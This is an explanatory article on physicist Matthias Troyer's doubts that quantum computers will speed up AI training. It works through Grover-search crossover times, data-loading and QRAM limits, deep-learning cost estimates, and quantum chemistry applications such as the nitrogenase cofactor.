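# Matthias Troyer's doubts about quantum machine learning and quantum speedups for AI

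## What has Matthias Troyer said about quantum computers and AI?

Matthias Troyer is an Austrian computational physicist who leads the design of Microsoft's quantum computer and the search for uses for it. Quantum computers use the behavior of matter at very small scales, and for certain calculations they need far fewer steps than an ordinary ("classical") computer. Companies and researchers have often proposed that quantum computers will speed up machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from examples. Troyer has publicly doubted this since 2015, at least when the examples are classical data, meaning ordinary recorded information such as text, images and tables. He expects quantum computers to be useful in chemistry and materials science, and more recently he has suggested that their results there could help to train AI models.

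Troyer earned his doctorate at ETH Zurich in 1994 and later became professor of computational physics there. He spent much of his career simulating quantum materials on the fastest classical supercomputers he could get. In 2011 he started to think about what quantum computers might be good for. He recalled in Physics Today's *Quantum computing researcher Matthias Troyer on his move from academia to industry* (2025) that one colleague scoffed, "You think quantum machines are real." He joined Microsoft in 2017, and according to his official Microsoft biography, *Matthias Troyer*, he is responsible for the architecture of its quantum computer and for its applications.

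### Qubits, speedups and Grover's algorithm

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer, can be in a combination of the two, called a superposition. To describe N qubits, a classical computer has to store 2^N numbers, so every extra qubit doubles the memory it needs. In *High performance quantum computing or how to program the future quantum computer*, lecture slides from about 2015, Troyer put the requirement at 16 gigabytes for 30 qubits, which a laptop can hold, and 16 petabytes for 50, which takes a top supercomputer.

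In the slides, Troyer called it a common misconception that a quantum computer tries every possible answer at once. A measurement returns just one of the results, at random, so a useful quantum algorithm has to combine all of them into a single answer and measure that.

Physical qubits are also error-prone, so engineers plan to use error correction to combine many of them, perhaps hundreds or thousands, into one reliable "logical" qubit.

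A quantum algorithm achieves "quantum speedup" if its running time grows more slowly with the size of the problem than that of the best known classical algorithm. Before he joined Microsoft, Troyer led a team that looked for quantum speedup in the machines of D-Wave, a company that sells special-purpose quantum devices for optimization problems. In *Matthias Troyer on Quantum Computers*, a January 2015 interview, Muehlhauser quoted the team's finding that the D-Wave Two showed no evidence of quantum speedup over the whole set of test problems and that results on subsets of it were inconclusive.

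Everything Troyer has said since depends heavily on the size of the speedup. With a quadratic speedup, a quantum computer needs about X steps where a classical one needs about X squared. With an exponential speedup, the number of classical steps grows exponentially, for example doubling with each particle added to a simulation, while the number of quantum steps grows only polynomially, for example as the cube of the number of particles.

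The best-known quadratic speedup is Grover's search algorithm, which finds one marked item among N unsorted ones. A classical computer has to check about N/2 of them on average. Grover's algorithm starts with all N items in an equal superposition, where each has an amplitude of 1/√N (the square of the amplitude is the probability of measuring that item). Each round makes one oracle call, which evaluates a function that recognizes the marked item and flips the sign of its amplitude. The round then reflects all the amplitudes about their average. The marked item's amplitude grows by roughly 2/√N in each of the early rounds, and after about 0.79 × √N rounds (fewer than 800 for a million items), a measurement almost certainly returns that item.

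In his slides, Troyer objected to the usual description of Grover's algorithm as "searching a database." Storing the N entries takes hardware in proportion to N, and that much special-purpose classical hardware can do the same search in about log N time, far less than the √N time Grover's algorithm needs. He concluded that Grover's algorithm helps only if the computer can calculate the entries as it needs them.

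### The 2015 answer

Muehlhauser conducted the interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. He asked Troyer what large quantum computers would do for AI and machine learning, and mentioned a 2013 paper in which Esma Aïmeur and colleagues seemed optimistic about speeding up some learning methods with variants of Grover's algorithm.

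Troyer had not read the paper and gave a general answer. He thought quantum machine learning would be most useful for quantum data, meaning data from quantum experiments. With classical data, a quantum algorithm has to read the data first, so it "cannot do better than linear effort in the size of the data." Since efficient classical algorithms already exist for many machine learning problems, he said, people would need "better ideas than just speeding up classical machine learning algorithms on quantum hardware."

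Reading n records takes at least n steps on any machine. If a classical method learns from them in n² steps, a quantum version can at best reduce that to n, so an exponential speedup is impossible. Going from n³ steps to n would still be an enormous gain for large n, if the quantum steps were anywhere near as fast as the classical ones. Troyer did not discuss the speed of the steps in this answer, so on its own the 2015 argument limits how much quantum computers could help with classical data but doesn't show that they can't help.

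His slides from about the same time go further. One lists popular hopes for quantum computing, with "realize artificial intelligence" next to curing cancer and fighting hunger, and the next calls this "a list for a quantum wishing well." He then worked through some candidate applications. The most relevant to machine learning is solving large systems of linear equations, which many learning methods rely on. In 2009 Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published a quantum algorithm that solves N equations in about log N time, in theory an exponential speedup. According to Troyer's slides, this requires that the user need only a small part of the answer, about log N bits, that the equations be numerically well behaved, and that the quantum computer have an efficient way to apply the table of coefficients.

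Large datasets make that last condition hard to meet. If the table has N² different entries, the computer generally needs about N² operations just to load them. In 2014, Lloyd, Masoud Mohseni and Patrick Rebentrost had proposed a way around this using QRAM (quantum random access memory), a hypothetical device that would let a quantum computer look up many stored items in superposition. By Troyer's count, building the device would take about N² gates and qubits, plus about N³ steps of classical preparation. Gaussian elimination, the textbook classical method, also takes about N³ steps to solve the equations outright.

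In the same slides, Troyer credits the algorithm with "a definite exponential speedup" on another problem, the scattering of electromagnetic waves off an object. In that problem, a few curves describe the object's shape, and the computer can calculate the coefficients as it needs them. So he objected to feeding the algorithm a lot of data, not to the algorithm itself.

### The second reason: slow operations

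In Russell's *ISC Keynote* (2021), an interview for the trade publication HPCwire, Troyer estimated that a classical chip of the day could do about a billion times more operations in a given time than the quantum computer Microsoft planned to build. He concluded that loading data would be slow, and he therefore wanted to "bust" the myth that quantum computing will solve big data problems. He also concluded that a quadratic speedup like Grover's would take too long to make up for a billionfold difference in speed. He said the problems worth pursuing were "small data problems that are big compute problems," preferably with an exponential speedup.

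He did not rule out machine learning. He told Russell that quantum computers "could be useful for machine learning or small data problems," and that nobody yet knew what other uses would turn up. He was speaking loosely, so the remark probably shouldn't be given much weight, but it is consistent with his 2015 answer, in which the problem was also the amount of classical data rather than learning itself.

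Troyer also described a problem unrelated to hardware. Researchers in quantum machine learning and quantum optimization had several times seen hints of an exponential speedup, he said, but others then wrote classical algorithms, modeled on the quantum ones, that kept almost all of the advantage. Troyer considered this good news for anyone who just wants the problem solved. He gave the example of a project with Case Western University in Cleveland that designed pulse sequences for magnetic resonance imaging using a classical optimization method inspired by quantum annealing (the technique behind D-Wave's machines). By his account, it cut the scan time to a third at the same quality.

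In May 2023 Troyer and Torsten Hoefler, a specialist in high-performance computing, published a paper in *Communications of the ACM* that compares a hypothetical future quantum computer with a single graphics chip of the kind used for AI. Troyer summarized the paper for customers in a Microsoft blog post, *Quantum Advantage*, which is his plainest statement on AI training in his own words. He wrote that classical computing is better for applications that rely on large datasets, because the bandwidth of quantum systems is too low. He gave two examples, searching databases and "training machine-learning models on large datasets".

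His most quoted remark came that December, in Edd Gent's "Quantum Computing's Hard, Cold Reality Check," an IEEE Spectrum article that StatNano (2023) reposted in full. Troyer told Gent that quantum computers will really shine only on small-data problems with exponential speedups, and added, "All the rest is beautiful theory, but will not be practical." Gent also writes, paraphrasing Troyer, that data-intensive applications like machine learning are almost certainly out of reach for the foreseeable future. Troyer may well have put it that strongly, but he doesn't mention machine learning in the quoted remarks, so the blog post is the safer source for his view of it.

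Troyer told Gent that the paper had made little impression on quantum researchers, but that many Microsoft customers were grateful for some clarity. He said he had seen a number of companies shrink or close their quantum teams, particularly in finance. (The article originally said he had seen cuts in the life sciences too, which IEEE Spectrum corrected on December 28.) The paper probably didn't cause these cuts. Yuval Boger of the quantum computing company QuEra, who had noticed the same trend, told Gent that it came partly from the new interest in AI since large language models arrived.

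Researchers' lack of reaction does not necessarily mean they disagreed. Scott Aaronson, a leading quantum computing theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Gent that skepticism about quantum machine learning, optimization and finance had always been warranted. "If people are just now coming around to that," he said, "well then, welcome."

### Doubts about uses, not about the machine

Gent presented Troyer as one of a small group of prominent skeptics, but Troyer has consistently been optimistic that quantum computers will work. When Muehlhauser asked in 2015 how likely an uncontroversial 500-qubit quantum computer was within 20 years, Troyer said he was "very confident." He meant 500 long-lived logical qubits. He expected the first one within five to ten years and the other 499 less than ten years after that.

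The forecast has held up reasonably well so far. In December 2023, almost nine years after it was made, a team from Harvard and QuEra made 48 logical qubits out of 280 physical ones, according to the article that StatNano reposted. That is about six physical qubits per logical qubit. Troyer had assumed hundreds to thousands, so these logical qubits were presumably much less durable than the ones he had in mind.

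### AI as a partner since 2024

In September 2024, Troyer (2024) gave a conference keynote, *Hope Versus Hype*, whose full title paired quantum computing with AI. He was still using that title in 2026, and his abstracts from that year keep the old list of applications. In the abstract for *Hope Versus Hype*, a talk that April at the SLAC accelerator laboratory in California, Troyer (2026) named one primary class of practical use apart from codebreaking, the simulation of quantum systems. According to the abstract, quantum computers will "operate alongside" AI. Troyer (2026) had used nearly the same text in January for a colloquium at RIKEN, the Japanese research institute. Neither abstract suggests that quantum computers will speed up the training of AI models.

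Troyer proposes using quantum computers to supply some of AI's training data. Scientists already use AI to predict the properties of materials, he told Physics Today in September 2025, but "AI models are never better than the data they train on," and the classical simulations that produce much of those data are approximate. Better data from quantum computers would make the models more accurate. He said the big impact was "perhaps five years out." The summary of his November 2025 lecture in Microsoft's *Utility-scale quantum applications* describes the plan as teaching AI the laws of quantum physics (the company's phrase, not necessarily his). In 2026 he set out the plan in an essay with Chi Chen of the rival company IonQ.

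This is consistent with his earlier doubts, because the data would start out inside the quantum computer, so nobody would have to load a large dataset into it, and the training would stay on classical chips. But his statement to Physics Today that the goal of having generative AI design materials "requires quantum computers" looks too strong. In *Transatlantic Perspectives*, an undated interview about scientific ties between Austria and the United States, he reported that his team had used AI to develop new battery materials within weeks instead of years. No quantum computer was then powerful enough to have contributed much to that work.

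In the same interview, while urging Austria and Europe to embrace AI, Troyer cited ChatGPT as an example of how AI is changing the way people interact with computers. He did not connect it with quantum computing, so it would be wrong to quote the remark as a prediction about quantum speedups for large language models.

### Microsoft's interest

Troyer's employer, Microsoft, has a financial interest in both parts of his message. It is building a quantum computer, and it also rents out classical computing power for AI. In June 2026 it unveiled a new quantum chip and said it expects to have commercially useful machines by 2029, according to Dunya News' *Microsoft reveals new quantum chip made with AI* (2026). In the 2023 blog post, Troyer described the hypothetical quantum computer he analyzed as "a machine like the one Microsoft is engineering right now." He also told readers with data-heavy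 applications that they would most likely get the best results from Azure, Microsoft's classical cloud service.

Troyer's doubts about quantum machine learning predate his job at Microsoft, which is some evidence that he didn't form them because of the job. That evidence is weaker because, by his own account in *Transatlantic Perspectives*, he had already supported Microsoft's quantum program for more than a decade, as a consultant and research partner, when he joined in 2017. But he has also spent years telling customers to expect fewer uses for quantum computing, even though a company that sells it has an obvious reason to promise more.

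## Why would slow operations and slow data transfer rule out training AI models?

Troyer's doubts rest on a short calculation. In *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, which Troyer summarized for Microsoft's customers, Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023) worked out how long a computation has to run before a quantum computer finishes ahead of a classical chip. Training an AI model consists mostly of multiplications and takes a lot of data, so the answer depends on how fast each machine can multiply and read data.

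The classical chip has 54 billion transistors, about as many as Nvidia's A100 graphics chip. The quantum computer, which might exist "in the next decades", has 10,000 logical qubits, and each operation on them (a "gate") takes 10 microseconds. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes 200 gates in a row, or 2 milliseconds. Each multiplier occupies about 474 logical qubits, so the machine has room for 21 of them, and together they do about 10,500 multiplications a second. An A100 does 195 trillion a second. A custom chip with the same number of transistors, designed only for multiplication, would do 550 trillion, about 50 billion times as many as the quantum computer.

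Such a quantum computer would be far too slow for ordinary training. Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model took 21 days to train on 2,048 A100 chips (Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues, 2026, *A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training*). At the rates above, the quantum computer would need about two trillion years to do the same multiplications, so it could compete only if a quantum algorithm needed far fewer of them.

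Hoefler and colleagues deliberately favored the quantum computer in their comparison. They did not count additions, and they assumed that every qubit can interact directly with every other while all of them work at once. They acknowledge in a footnote that no known error-correction scheme allows this without a slowdown of at least about √N for N qubits, or roughly a factor of 100 for 10,000 qubits.

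### The crossover time

Take a problem with a quadratic speedup. The quantum computer makes X oracle calls and the classical chip makes X². Let each call contain M multiplications, and let one multiplication take a time t_q on the quantum computer and t_c on the classical chip. Then the quantum computer needs X × M × t_q in total, and the classical chip needs X² × M × t_c. The two are equal when X = t_q / t_c, which on the custom-chip figures is about 52 billion calls. Putting that back into the quantum running time gives

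crossover time = M × t_q² / t_c

With one multiplication per call, the crossover time is about 5 million seconds, or 58 days. With 1,000 multiplications per call, it is about 160 years. Against the A100, which is slower than the custom chip, the figures are about 20 days and 56 years. Hoefler and colleagues write that even a single operation per call leads to crossover times of "several months", while Troyer has elsewhere spoken of centuries. The two statements are compatible because the time grows in proportion to M, the number of multiplications per call, and a useful function contains more than one.

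They also limited the quantum computer to a million seconds, which they round to two weeks, and calculated how many 16-bit multiplications each call could contain if it is to finish before the classical computer. With a quadratic speedup, the limit is 0.2, less than one multiplication. It rises to 45,800 with a cubic speedup, where X quantum calls do the work of X³ classical ones, and to 2.8 million with a quartic speedup (X⁴). The limit rises this quickly because a larger speedup makes up for the slow gates after far fewer calls, about 230,000 for a cubic speedup compared with 52 billion for a quadratic one.

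A single call in machine learning could far exceed those budgets. Suppose someone uses a Grover-type search to look for good weights (the numbers that a neural network learns) in a network that has a billion of them. Each call has to run the network, which takes about a billion multiplications for a single piece of text. The crossover time is then about 160 million years. A cubic speedup would reduce it to roughly 700 years and a quartic one to about 11. The conclusion that "at least cubic or quartic speedups" are necessary is therefore somewhat mild for AI.

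The classical chip loses most of its lead in one case, when every operation in the function has to wait for the one before. The chip then can't use its many units in parallel, and Hoefler and colleagues estimate that an A100 slows down by a factor of about 100,000. They call this case extremely unrealistic, and say that even then a call could contain only several thousand operations. Neural networks are close to the opposite case because most of their multiplications can run side by side, which is why graphics chips suit them so well.

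### Would better hardware change the answer?

Hoefler and colleagues generalize too far when they say their conclusions will hold even if quantum technology improves by several orders of magnitude. The crossover time grows with the square of the quantum time per operation, so gates that are 100 times faster would shorten it by a factor of 10,000, from 160 years to about six days. A machine with 100 times as many qubits would have the same effect, because it could fit 100 times as many multipliers.

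For the billion-weight network, though, the claim still holds by a wide margin. Reducing 160 million years to a million seconds would require gates about 70,000 times faster. Each gate would then take 0.14 nanoseconds, less than one clock cycle of the A100.

The comparison is also with a single classical chip. If 100,000 chips share the work, t_c is effectively 100,000 times smaller and the crossover time 100,000 times longer, so six days become about 1,600 years. One could fairly object that this compares a whole data center with one quantum computer. With 100,000 quantum computers, each could take on one chip's share of the search, and the crossover time would return to six days. A fair comparison therefore depends on how many classical chips one can buy for the price of a quantum computer, which Hoefler and colleagues don't address.

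Babbush, McClean and colleagues at Google had already looked at both effects in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (2020). They used the same kind of formula but assumed less optimistic hardware, on which one logical gate of the type needed for arithmetic takes 170 microseconds. Their main example is simulated annealing, a standard optimization method that tries random changes and tends to keep the ones that help. The table shows how long the quantum computer would have to run before it overtook a classical one, depending on the speedup and on how much faster the classical computer gets by working in parallel. Only the quadratic speedup is realistic for this method. They included the others to show how much the size of the speedup matters.

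| Speedup | One classical core | 1,000 times faster | 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 320 days | 880 years | 880,000 years |
| Cubic | 58 minutes | 1.3 days | 40 days |
| Quartic | 2.9 minutes | 29 minutes | 4.9 hours |

Babbush and colleagues then recalculated the 880 years in the middle column for faster quantum gates. Gates 10 times faster reduce it to 8.8 years, 100 times faster to 32 days, and 1,000 times faster to 7.7 hours. They thought a thousandfold speedup would probably take a major breakthrough, because error correction has to measure qubits as it goes and a gate can't be faster than the measurement. They were more careful here than Hoefler and colleagues, writing that a thousandfold improvement would materially change the picture.

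A newer paper, *Practical advantage beyond the quadratic speedup limit with fully-quantum walks* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion about a related method, quantum walks, the quantum counterpart of random walks. It reports that they overtake classical walks only after about 1,000 years, even under optimistic assumptions about hardware, and that a method with a larger speedup does much better.

Majorana 2, the chip that Microsoft unveiled in June, has 12 qubits, according to Quartz (2026). Chetan Nayak, who leads the company's quantum hardware work, reports in *The Majorana 2 quantum processor* that its operations take on the order of a microsecond and its qubits last 20 seconds on average, over 1,000 times longer than in the previous chip. These figures are for physical qubits, before error correction. Babbush and colleagues also assumed a basic cycle of one microsecond, and estimated that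 error correction would raise this to 170 microseconds per logical gate. Microsoft's design differs from theirs and may need less correction. But even if correction took no time, one-microsecond gates would be only 10 times faster than Hoefler and colleagues assumed, and the 160 years would shrink to about 19 months.

Microsoft's 2029 target is four years earlier than its previous one, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft used agentic AI to make its quantum chip 1,000 times more*. Microsoft says in *Introducing Majorana 2* that more than a million of its qubits fit on one chip. At 100 to 1,000 physical qubits per logical qubit, a million would make 1,000 to 10,000 logical qubits, so a full chip could at best match the machine in the 2023 paper. Microsoft is also far from certain to meet its target. Howlett (2026) reported in Scientific American's *Microsoft announces an upgrade to its quantum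 chip* that experts doubt the company's earlier chip ever worked. If Microsoft does meet the target, its computer should be roughly the kind that Troyer and his coauthors assumed when they reached their negative conclusion.

### Getting the data in

Hoefler and colleagues also argue that quantum computers are limited by how slowly they move data in and out. They assume that a quantum computer needs one gate operation to read one bit. If 10,000 qubits each read a bit every 10 microseconds, the computer reads a billion bits a second, or 1 Gbit/s. They estimate 10,000 Gbit/s for the A100, a classical chip. If reading the data takes up most of the time, the A100 finishes first, and a better quantum algorithm doesn't help.

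A training set of ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) would be about the size of the largest text datasets. If each token were stored in 16 bits, the quantum computer would need about 44 hours to read the set once, while the classical chip would need 16 seconds. A single pass would still be bearable, because 44 hours is short compared with a training run of several weeks.

However, 10,000 qubits can't hold 160 trillion bits, so an algorithm whose oracle depends on the whole dataset has to reread all of it at every call. A Grover-type search through a trillion candidate models makes nearly a million calls, and a million passes at 44 hours each take about 5,000 years. Repeated access is therefore a much bigger obstacle than loading the data once. Trying all the candidates one by one on a single classical chip would take even longer, but nobody trains models that way. Ordinary training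 uses each batch of data to work out which way to adjust the weights, and large language models typically see most of their text only once or a few times.

Quantum random access memory (QRAM) is supposed to remove the data-transfer bottleneck. The best-known design, the "bucket brigade," puts N data items at the ends of a branching tree of switches. An ordinary lookup sets only the switches along one path, about log N of them. A lookup in superposition follows many paths at once, and the control system can't check which ones without destroying the superposition, so it has to send signals to all N switches every time.

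In *QRAM* (2023), Jaques and Rattew call such a memory "active" and object that anyone who can afford control hardware for N switches could instead use it to run a massively parallel classical algorithm, which in many applications would get the same result just as fast. *From Bits to Qubits* (2026), a review of ways to encode data for quantum computers, credits a related argument to a 2016 paper by Damian Steiger and Troyer.

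A "passive" QRAM, which carries out a lookup by itself once started, would avoid this problem. Jaques and Rattew found no convincing proposal for one. In October 2026, Jain, Dalzell and Hann published *Scalable Passive QRAM*, which presents what they describe as the first design whose energy use per lookup grows only with log N. In their design, the connections between the qubits stay fixed after manufacture, and a single excitation travels down the tree and back without outside control.

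This is a serious answer to one of the assumptions in the 2023 paper, which was that the quantum computer's gate rate limits any scalable QRAM. But it is a blueprint, and a small one. Jain and colleagues estimate that the largest silicon wafers now in industrial use could hold about 500 megabytes. The ten trillion tokens take up 20 terabytes, so they would fill about 37,000 wafers. Protecting the lookups from errors also still takes an amount of classical computing that grows in proportion to N, and for this reason Jain and colleagues say they have not yet fully justified the usual assumption that QRAM is cheap. As things stand, they agree with Troyer. They write that the cost of loading data makes big-data applications "essentially dead on arrival" as candidates for practical quantum advantage. (A 2026 method called quantum oracle sketching, from *Exponential quantum advantage in processing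 massive classical data* (2026), tries to do without QRAM.)

### Estimates for deep learning

Hoefler and colleagues treated machine learning as one item in a long list. In *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* (2025), Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues looked for quantum algorithms that could speed up each step of deep learning, the kind of machine learning that uses large neural networks.

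They compared the machines by price, which avoids choosing how many chips to compare with one quantum computer. A dollar buys a bit less than a second on one of IBM's 27-qubit processors, which they estimated would amount to about 100,000 logical operations after error correction. A dollar spent on Nvidia's H100 chips buys about 10^18 operations, so the quantum computer is slower by a factor of about 10^13. This figure is rough, partly because cloud prices for early machines may fall a lot, which would narrow the gap. But 27 physical qubits are too few to make even one well-protected logical qubit, so the estimate also includes operations the processor can't perform.

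Grover's algorithm could in principle give a quadratic speedup to the search for good hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training starts. With a slowdown of 10^13, the quantum computer is faster only when 10^13 × √N is less than N, where N is the number of candidate settings, so N must exceed 10^26. Gundlach and colleagues put the threshold at 10^24, presumably because their model allows for progress in hardware. The largest search they knew of in practice had tried several hundred settings. Even with Grover's algorithm, searching 10^24 settings would take about 10^12 training runs, all on the quantum computer.

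Multiplying matrices (tables of numbers) is most of the work in training and running neural networks. Multiplying two N-by-N matrices takes about N³ steps with the textbook method and about N² with a quantum algorithm, given QRAM and tolerance for a small error. The quantum algorithm therefore takes about N times fewer steps, so making up for a 10^13-fold slowdown requires matrices with about 10^13 rows. The matrices in Meta's largest Llama 3 model have around 16,000 rows. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the assumptions of their forecast, the date at which quantum matrix multiplication would become worthwhile almost always stayed beyond 2050.

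A quantum speedup is no more practical for attention, the step in which a language model compares every token in a text with every other. For N tokens, the computation required grows as N² on a classical computer and at best as N^1.5 on a quantum computer, and the quantum version works only if each token matters to few others. By the same estimate, the quantum version would become faster at about 10^26 tokens, ten trillion times the length of the training set in the example above.

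The exceptions are algorithms with exponential speedups. One of them sorts data into clusters, which developers do before training to remove duplicates and pick out useful examples. If its running time grows as log N instead of N, a quantum computer would be faster once a dataset had a few hundred trillion items, only tens of times the number of tokens in the largest text datasets. Slow gates alone therefore wouldn't rule it out, but the algorithm requires QRAM for the whole dataset, and the data have to fall into clear clusters.

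Gundlach and colleagues were "highly skeptical" of proposals to speed up training itself exponentially, because the conditions are so complicated. In November 2026, Wolf and colleagues made numerical estimates for the best known of these proposals, which turns training into a large set of linear equations for a quantum computer to solve. They assumed quantum gates 1,000 times faster than those in Troyer's paper and a classical processor that does only a billion operations a second. When they counted only the solving of the equations, the quantum computer became faster than a classical solver at about 1,000 parameters.

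Then they added the time needed to read out the answer. Each measurement destroys the quantum state, so the computer has to start again for the next one. Reading 100 weights to the accuracy they chose takes about ten billion runs. A classical computer also has to calculate the equations' coefficients from the training data, and that work grows in proportion to the size of the model, just as ordinary training does. With everything included, the quantum computer was faster only for models with more than 10^20 parameters, which would take more than 10^19 seconds, or about 300 billion years, to train.

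## Why does he favour chemistry, and how could that help AI?

Despite slow gates and slow data transfer, quantum computers could still be useful for problems with a small input and a speedup well beyond quadratic. Troyer's main example is working out how electrons behave in molecules and materials. The electrons' energy determines which reactions happen and how fast. A fairly short list of numbers describes the problem, but the number of possible electron arrangements grows exponentially with the size of the molecule.

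### The nitrogenase cofactor

Some bacteria use the enzyme nitrogenase to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia at ordinary temperature and pressure, while the industrial process that makes ammonia for fertilizer needs high temperatures, high pressures and a lot of energy. In the enzyme, the reaction takes place at the iron-molybdenum cofactor, a cluster of seven iron atoms and one molybdenum atom held together by sulfur and carbon. Chemists still don't know exactly how it works. *Elucidating Reaction Mechanisms on Quantum Computers* (Reiher, Wiebe and colleagues, 2016), which Troyer co-wrote, works out what a quantum computer would need to help find out.

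They modeled the cofactor as 54 electrons in 54 orbitals. The main input is a table with an interaction strength for every combination of four orbitals. It has 54⁴, or 8.5 million, entries, but many are equal by symmetry, which leaves about 1.1 million different numbers. At 32 bits each, they would load in about 0.04 seconds at the 1 Gbit/s that Troyer and his coauthors assumed in 2023, compared with 44 hours for the text dataset in the earlier example.

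The 27 electrons of each spin can occupy the 54 orbitals in about 2 × 10^15 ways, so both spins together have about 4 × 10^30 arrangements. The electrons are generally in a superposition of these, and an exact classical calculation has to store a number for each arrangement. Reiher and colleagues put the practical limit of that approach at 18 electrons in 18 orbitals, which have only 2.4 billion arrangements. A quantum computer can hold the superposition in 108 qubits, one for each combination of orbital and spin, where 1 means occupied and 0 means empty.

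To find the energy, the quantum computer starts from a guess at the electrons' state and simulates how it changes over time. A state with a definite energy rotates in phase at a rate proportional to that energy, so measuring the phase gives the energy. The output is a single number, which avoids the readout problem that made the estimates for training neural networks unfavourable. Chemists usually want the ground-state energy, the lowest possible, to within about 1 kilocalorie per mole ("chemical accuracy"). Reaction rates depend exponentially on energy differences, so even an error of that size changes a predicted rate at room temperature by a factor of about five.

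The input has to be small because the computer reads it again at every step of the simulation. In *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits* (2026), Kroell, Jacinto and colleagues at the quantum computing company Alice & Bob estimate that loading and applying a compressed form of the table takes 65 to 70% of the running time.

Reiher and colleagues estimated that roughly chemical accuracy would require 111 logical qubits, 10^14 of the most resource-intensive gates and 12 days. They estimated that ten times the accuracy would require 130 days and, at an error rate of one in a thousand, about 180 million physical qubits. But they assumed one such gate every 10 nanoseconds. Troyer's 2023 paper assumes one every 10 microseconds, which is 1,000 times slower and would stretch the 12 days to 32 years.

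Better algorithms have since made up for this, so a quantum computer that is hopeless for training a language model could, on paper, do this calculation in about an hour. *Efficient algorithms for quantum chemistry on modular quantum processors* (2025) reduces the count for the same model to 3.4 × 10^8 gates on 1,137 logical qubits, which would take about an hour at 10 microseconds per gate. Google's current estimate, which includes error correction, is 1.1 hours with 1.1 million physical qubits, or just under a month with 89,000 (Low, Huggins and colleagues, *A Denser Planar Surface Code*, 2026). Kroell and colleagues estimate about a day with 6,808 qubits, but on hardware in which one of the two main kinds of error almost never happens.

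### Is the speedup exponential?

Even if a quantum computer can feasibly do the calculation, a classical one may be able to as well. In *Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence that ground-state energies are in general exponentially easier to calculate on a quantum computer, and found none. The corresponding author was Garnet Chan, a theoretical chemist at Caltech, and his coauthors included Ryan Babbush of Google, who works on quantum algorithms.

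Much of their argument concerns the initial guess at the ground state. A run returns the ground-state energy with a probability equal to the guess's squared overlap with the true ground state. For clusters of iron and sulfur, the overlap of the simplest guesses shrinks exponentially with the number of metal atoms. For the cofactor, the probability is about one in ten million, so at 1.1 hours per run, one success would take over 1,000 years on average. Chemists can look for a better guess with classical methods, but a classical method that finds a good enough one may also be able to calculate the energy.

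Lee and colleagues also found that the computation needed for good approximate classical methods grew only polynomially in their examples. For chain-shaped hydrocarbons of up to 120 carbon atoms, it grew almost in proportion to length. Their evidence is weaker for materials with strongly interacting electrons, where they mostly had to use simplified models. They don't claim a proof, and they point out that a polynomial speedup could still be useful. By Troyer's 2023 calculation, a cubic or quartic speedup might be enough. But nobody has shown that chemistry in general offers one, so meeting his second condition remains a reasonable hope.

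The cofactor has become a less convincing example. Li, Li and colleagues (2018), in *The electronic complexity of the ground-state of the FeMo cofactor of nitrogenase*, showed that the 54-orbital model's ground state has none of the about 35 unpaired electrons that make the real cofactor difficult to simulate. Standard classical methods could therefore handle the model with modest resources, since they don't have to list all of its 10^30 arrangements. Li and colleagues thought the quantum resource estimates were still reasonable, and proposed a more realistic model with 113 electrons in 76 orbitals.

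In January 2026, Chan's group calculated the ground-state energy of that larger model too, in *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026). They realized that the cofactor has a great many competing states, most of which are individually simple. They started from 78,750 candidate configurations, ranked them with methods that need little computation, then used more demanding methods on the best ones. Their most cautious estimate has an uncertainty of 1.25 kilocalories per mole, and the largest part of the work took about 2.8 million processor-core hours.

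The result depends on extrapolation, for which there is no formal theory. The best guaranteed upper limit on the energy is almost 9 kilocalories per mole above the estimate. Zhai and colleagues calculate that closing this gap without extrapolating would take 23 hours in ideal conditions on Frontier, one of the world's largest supercomputers, compared with a published estimate of 8.6 hours on a quantum computer. A quantum computer could therefore still be useful for checking the answer. It would also need only a handful of runs instead of millions, because the classical ranking produced such a good guess. Lee and colleagues described this pattern, in which the method that finds the guess also finds the energy. Kroell and colleagues now treat the cofactor as a benchmark rather than a demonstration of quantum advantage, though their company would gain from claiming one.

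*The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry* (Koh, Gratsea and colleagues, 2026) compared the costs of quantum and classical computing for seven models, including the 76-orbital cofactor and three versions of a ruthenium catalyst from a 2021 paper that Troyer co-wrote. It priced the quantum computer at $7,000 an hour, the rate for a 36-qubit machine today, although the calculations need millions of physical qubits. Even at that price, classical computing was cheaper for six of the seven models. For the cofactor, the quantum computer would break even at between $721 and $12,114 an hour, depending on how one extrapolates the classical cost.

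Larger systems did not always have higher break-even prices. A cluster with 36 orbitals broke even at about $170 an hour, and a ruthenium model with 100 orbitals at 11 cents. The prices also depend on the choice of hardware. Koh and colleagues assumed trapped ions with an error-correction cycle of 100 microseconds, while Google assumes 1 microsecond. If running times fell in proportion, the break-even prices would rise a hundredfold. A quantum computer at $7,000 an hour would then be the cheaper option for the 36-orbital cluster, but still far too expensive for the ruthenium model.

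Many quantum chemists remain optimistic. In *A Perspective on Quantum Computing Applications in Quantum Chemistry*, Alexeev, Batista and colleagues argue that classical methods still face exponential barriers for strongly interacting electrons in general, and that 25 to 100 logical qubits could already give new insights. One of their examples, a cluster with two iron atoms, is weak because classical computers can solve the standard model of it exactly. Their case is stronger for dynamics, such as how electrons behave after a molecule absorbs light. Lee and colleagues didn't examine dynamics, though they warned that classical shortcuts may exist there too.

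### Training AI on quantum data

Even a quantum computer that calculates energies well can handle only one structure at a time, and chemists often want to compare millions. Chi Chen and Troyer address this in "How Quantum Data Can Teach AI to Do Better Chemistry," a March essay in IEEE Spectrum (2026). They describe existing methods as rungs on a ladder. At the bottom, models that treat atoms as balls connected by springs can simulate millions of atoms. Further up, density functional theory, which averages the interactions between electrons, can handle a few hundred atoms. The most accurate methods, at the top, work only for tiny molecules or for a subset of the electrons.

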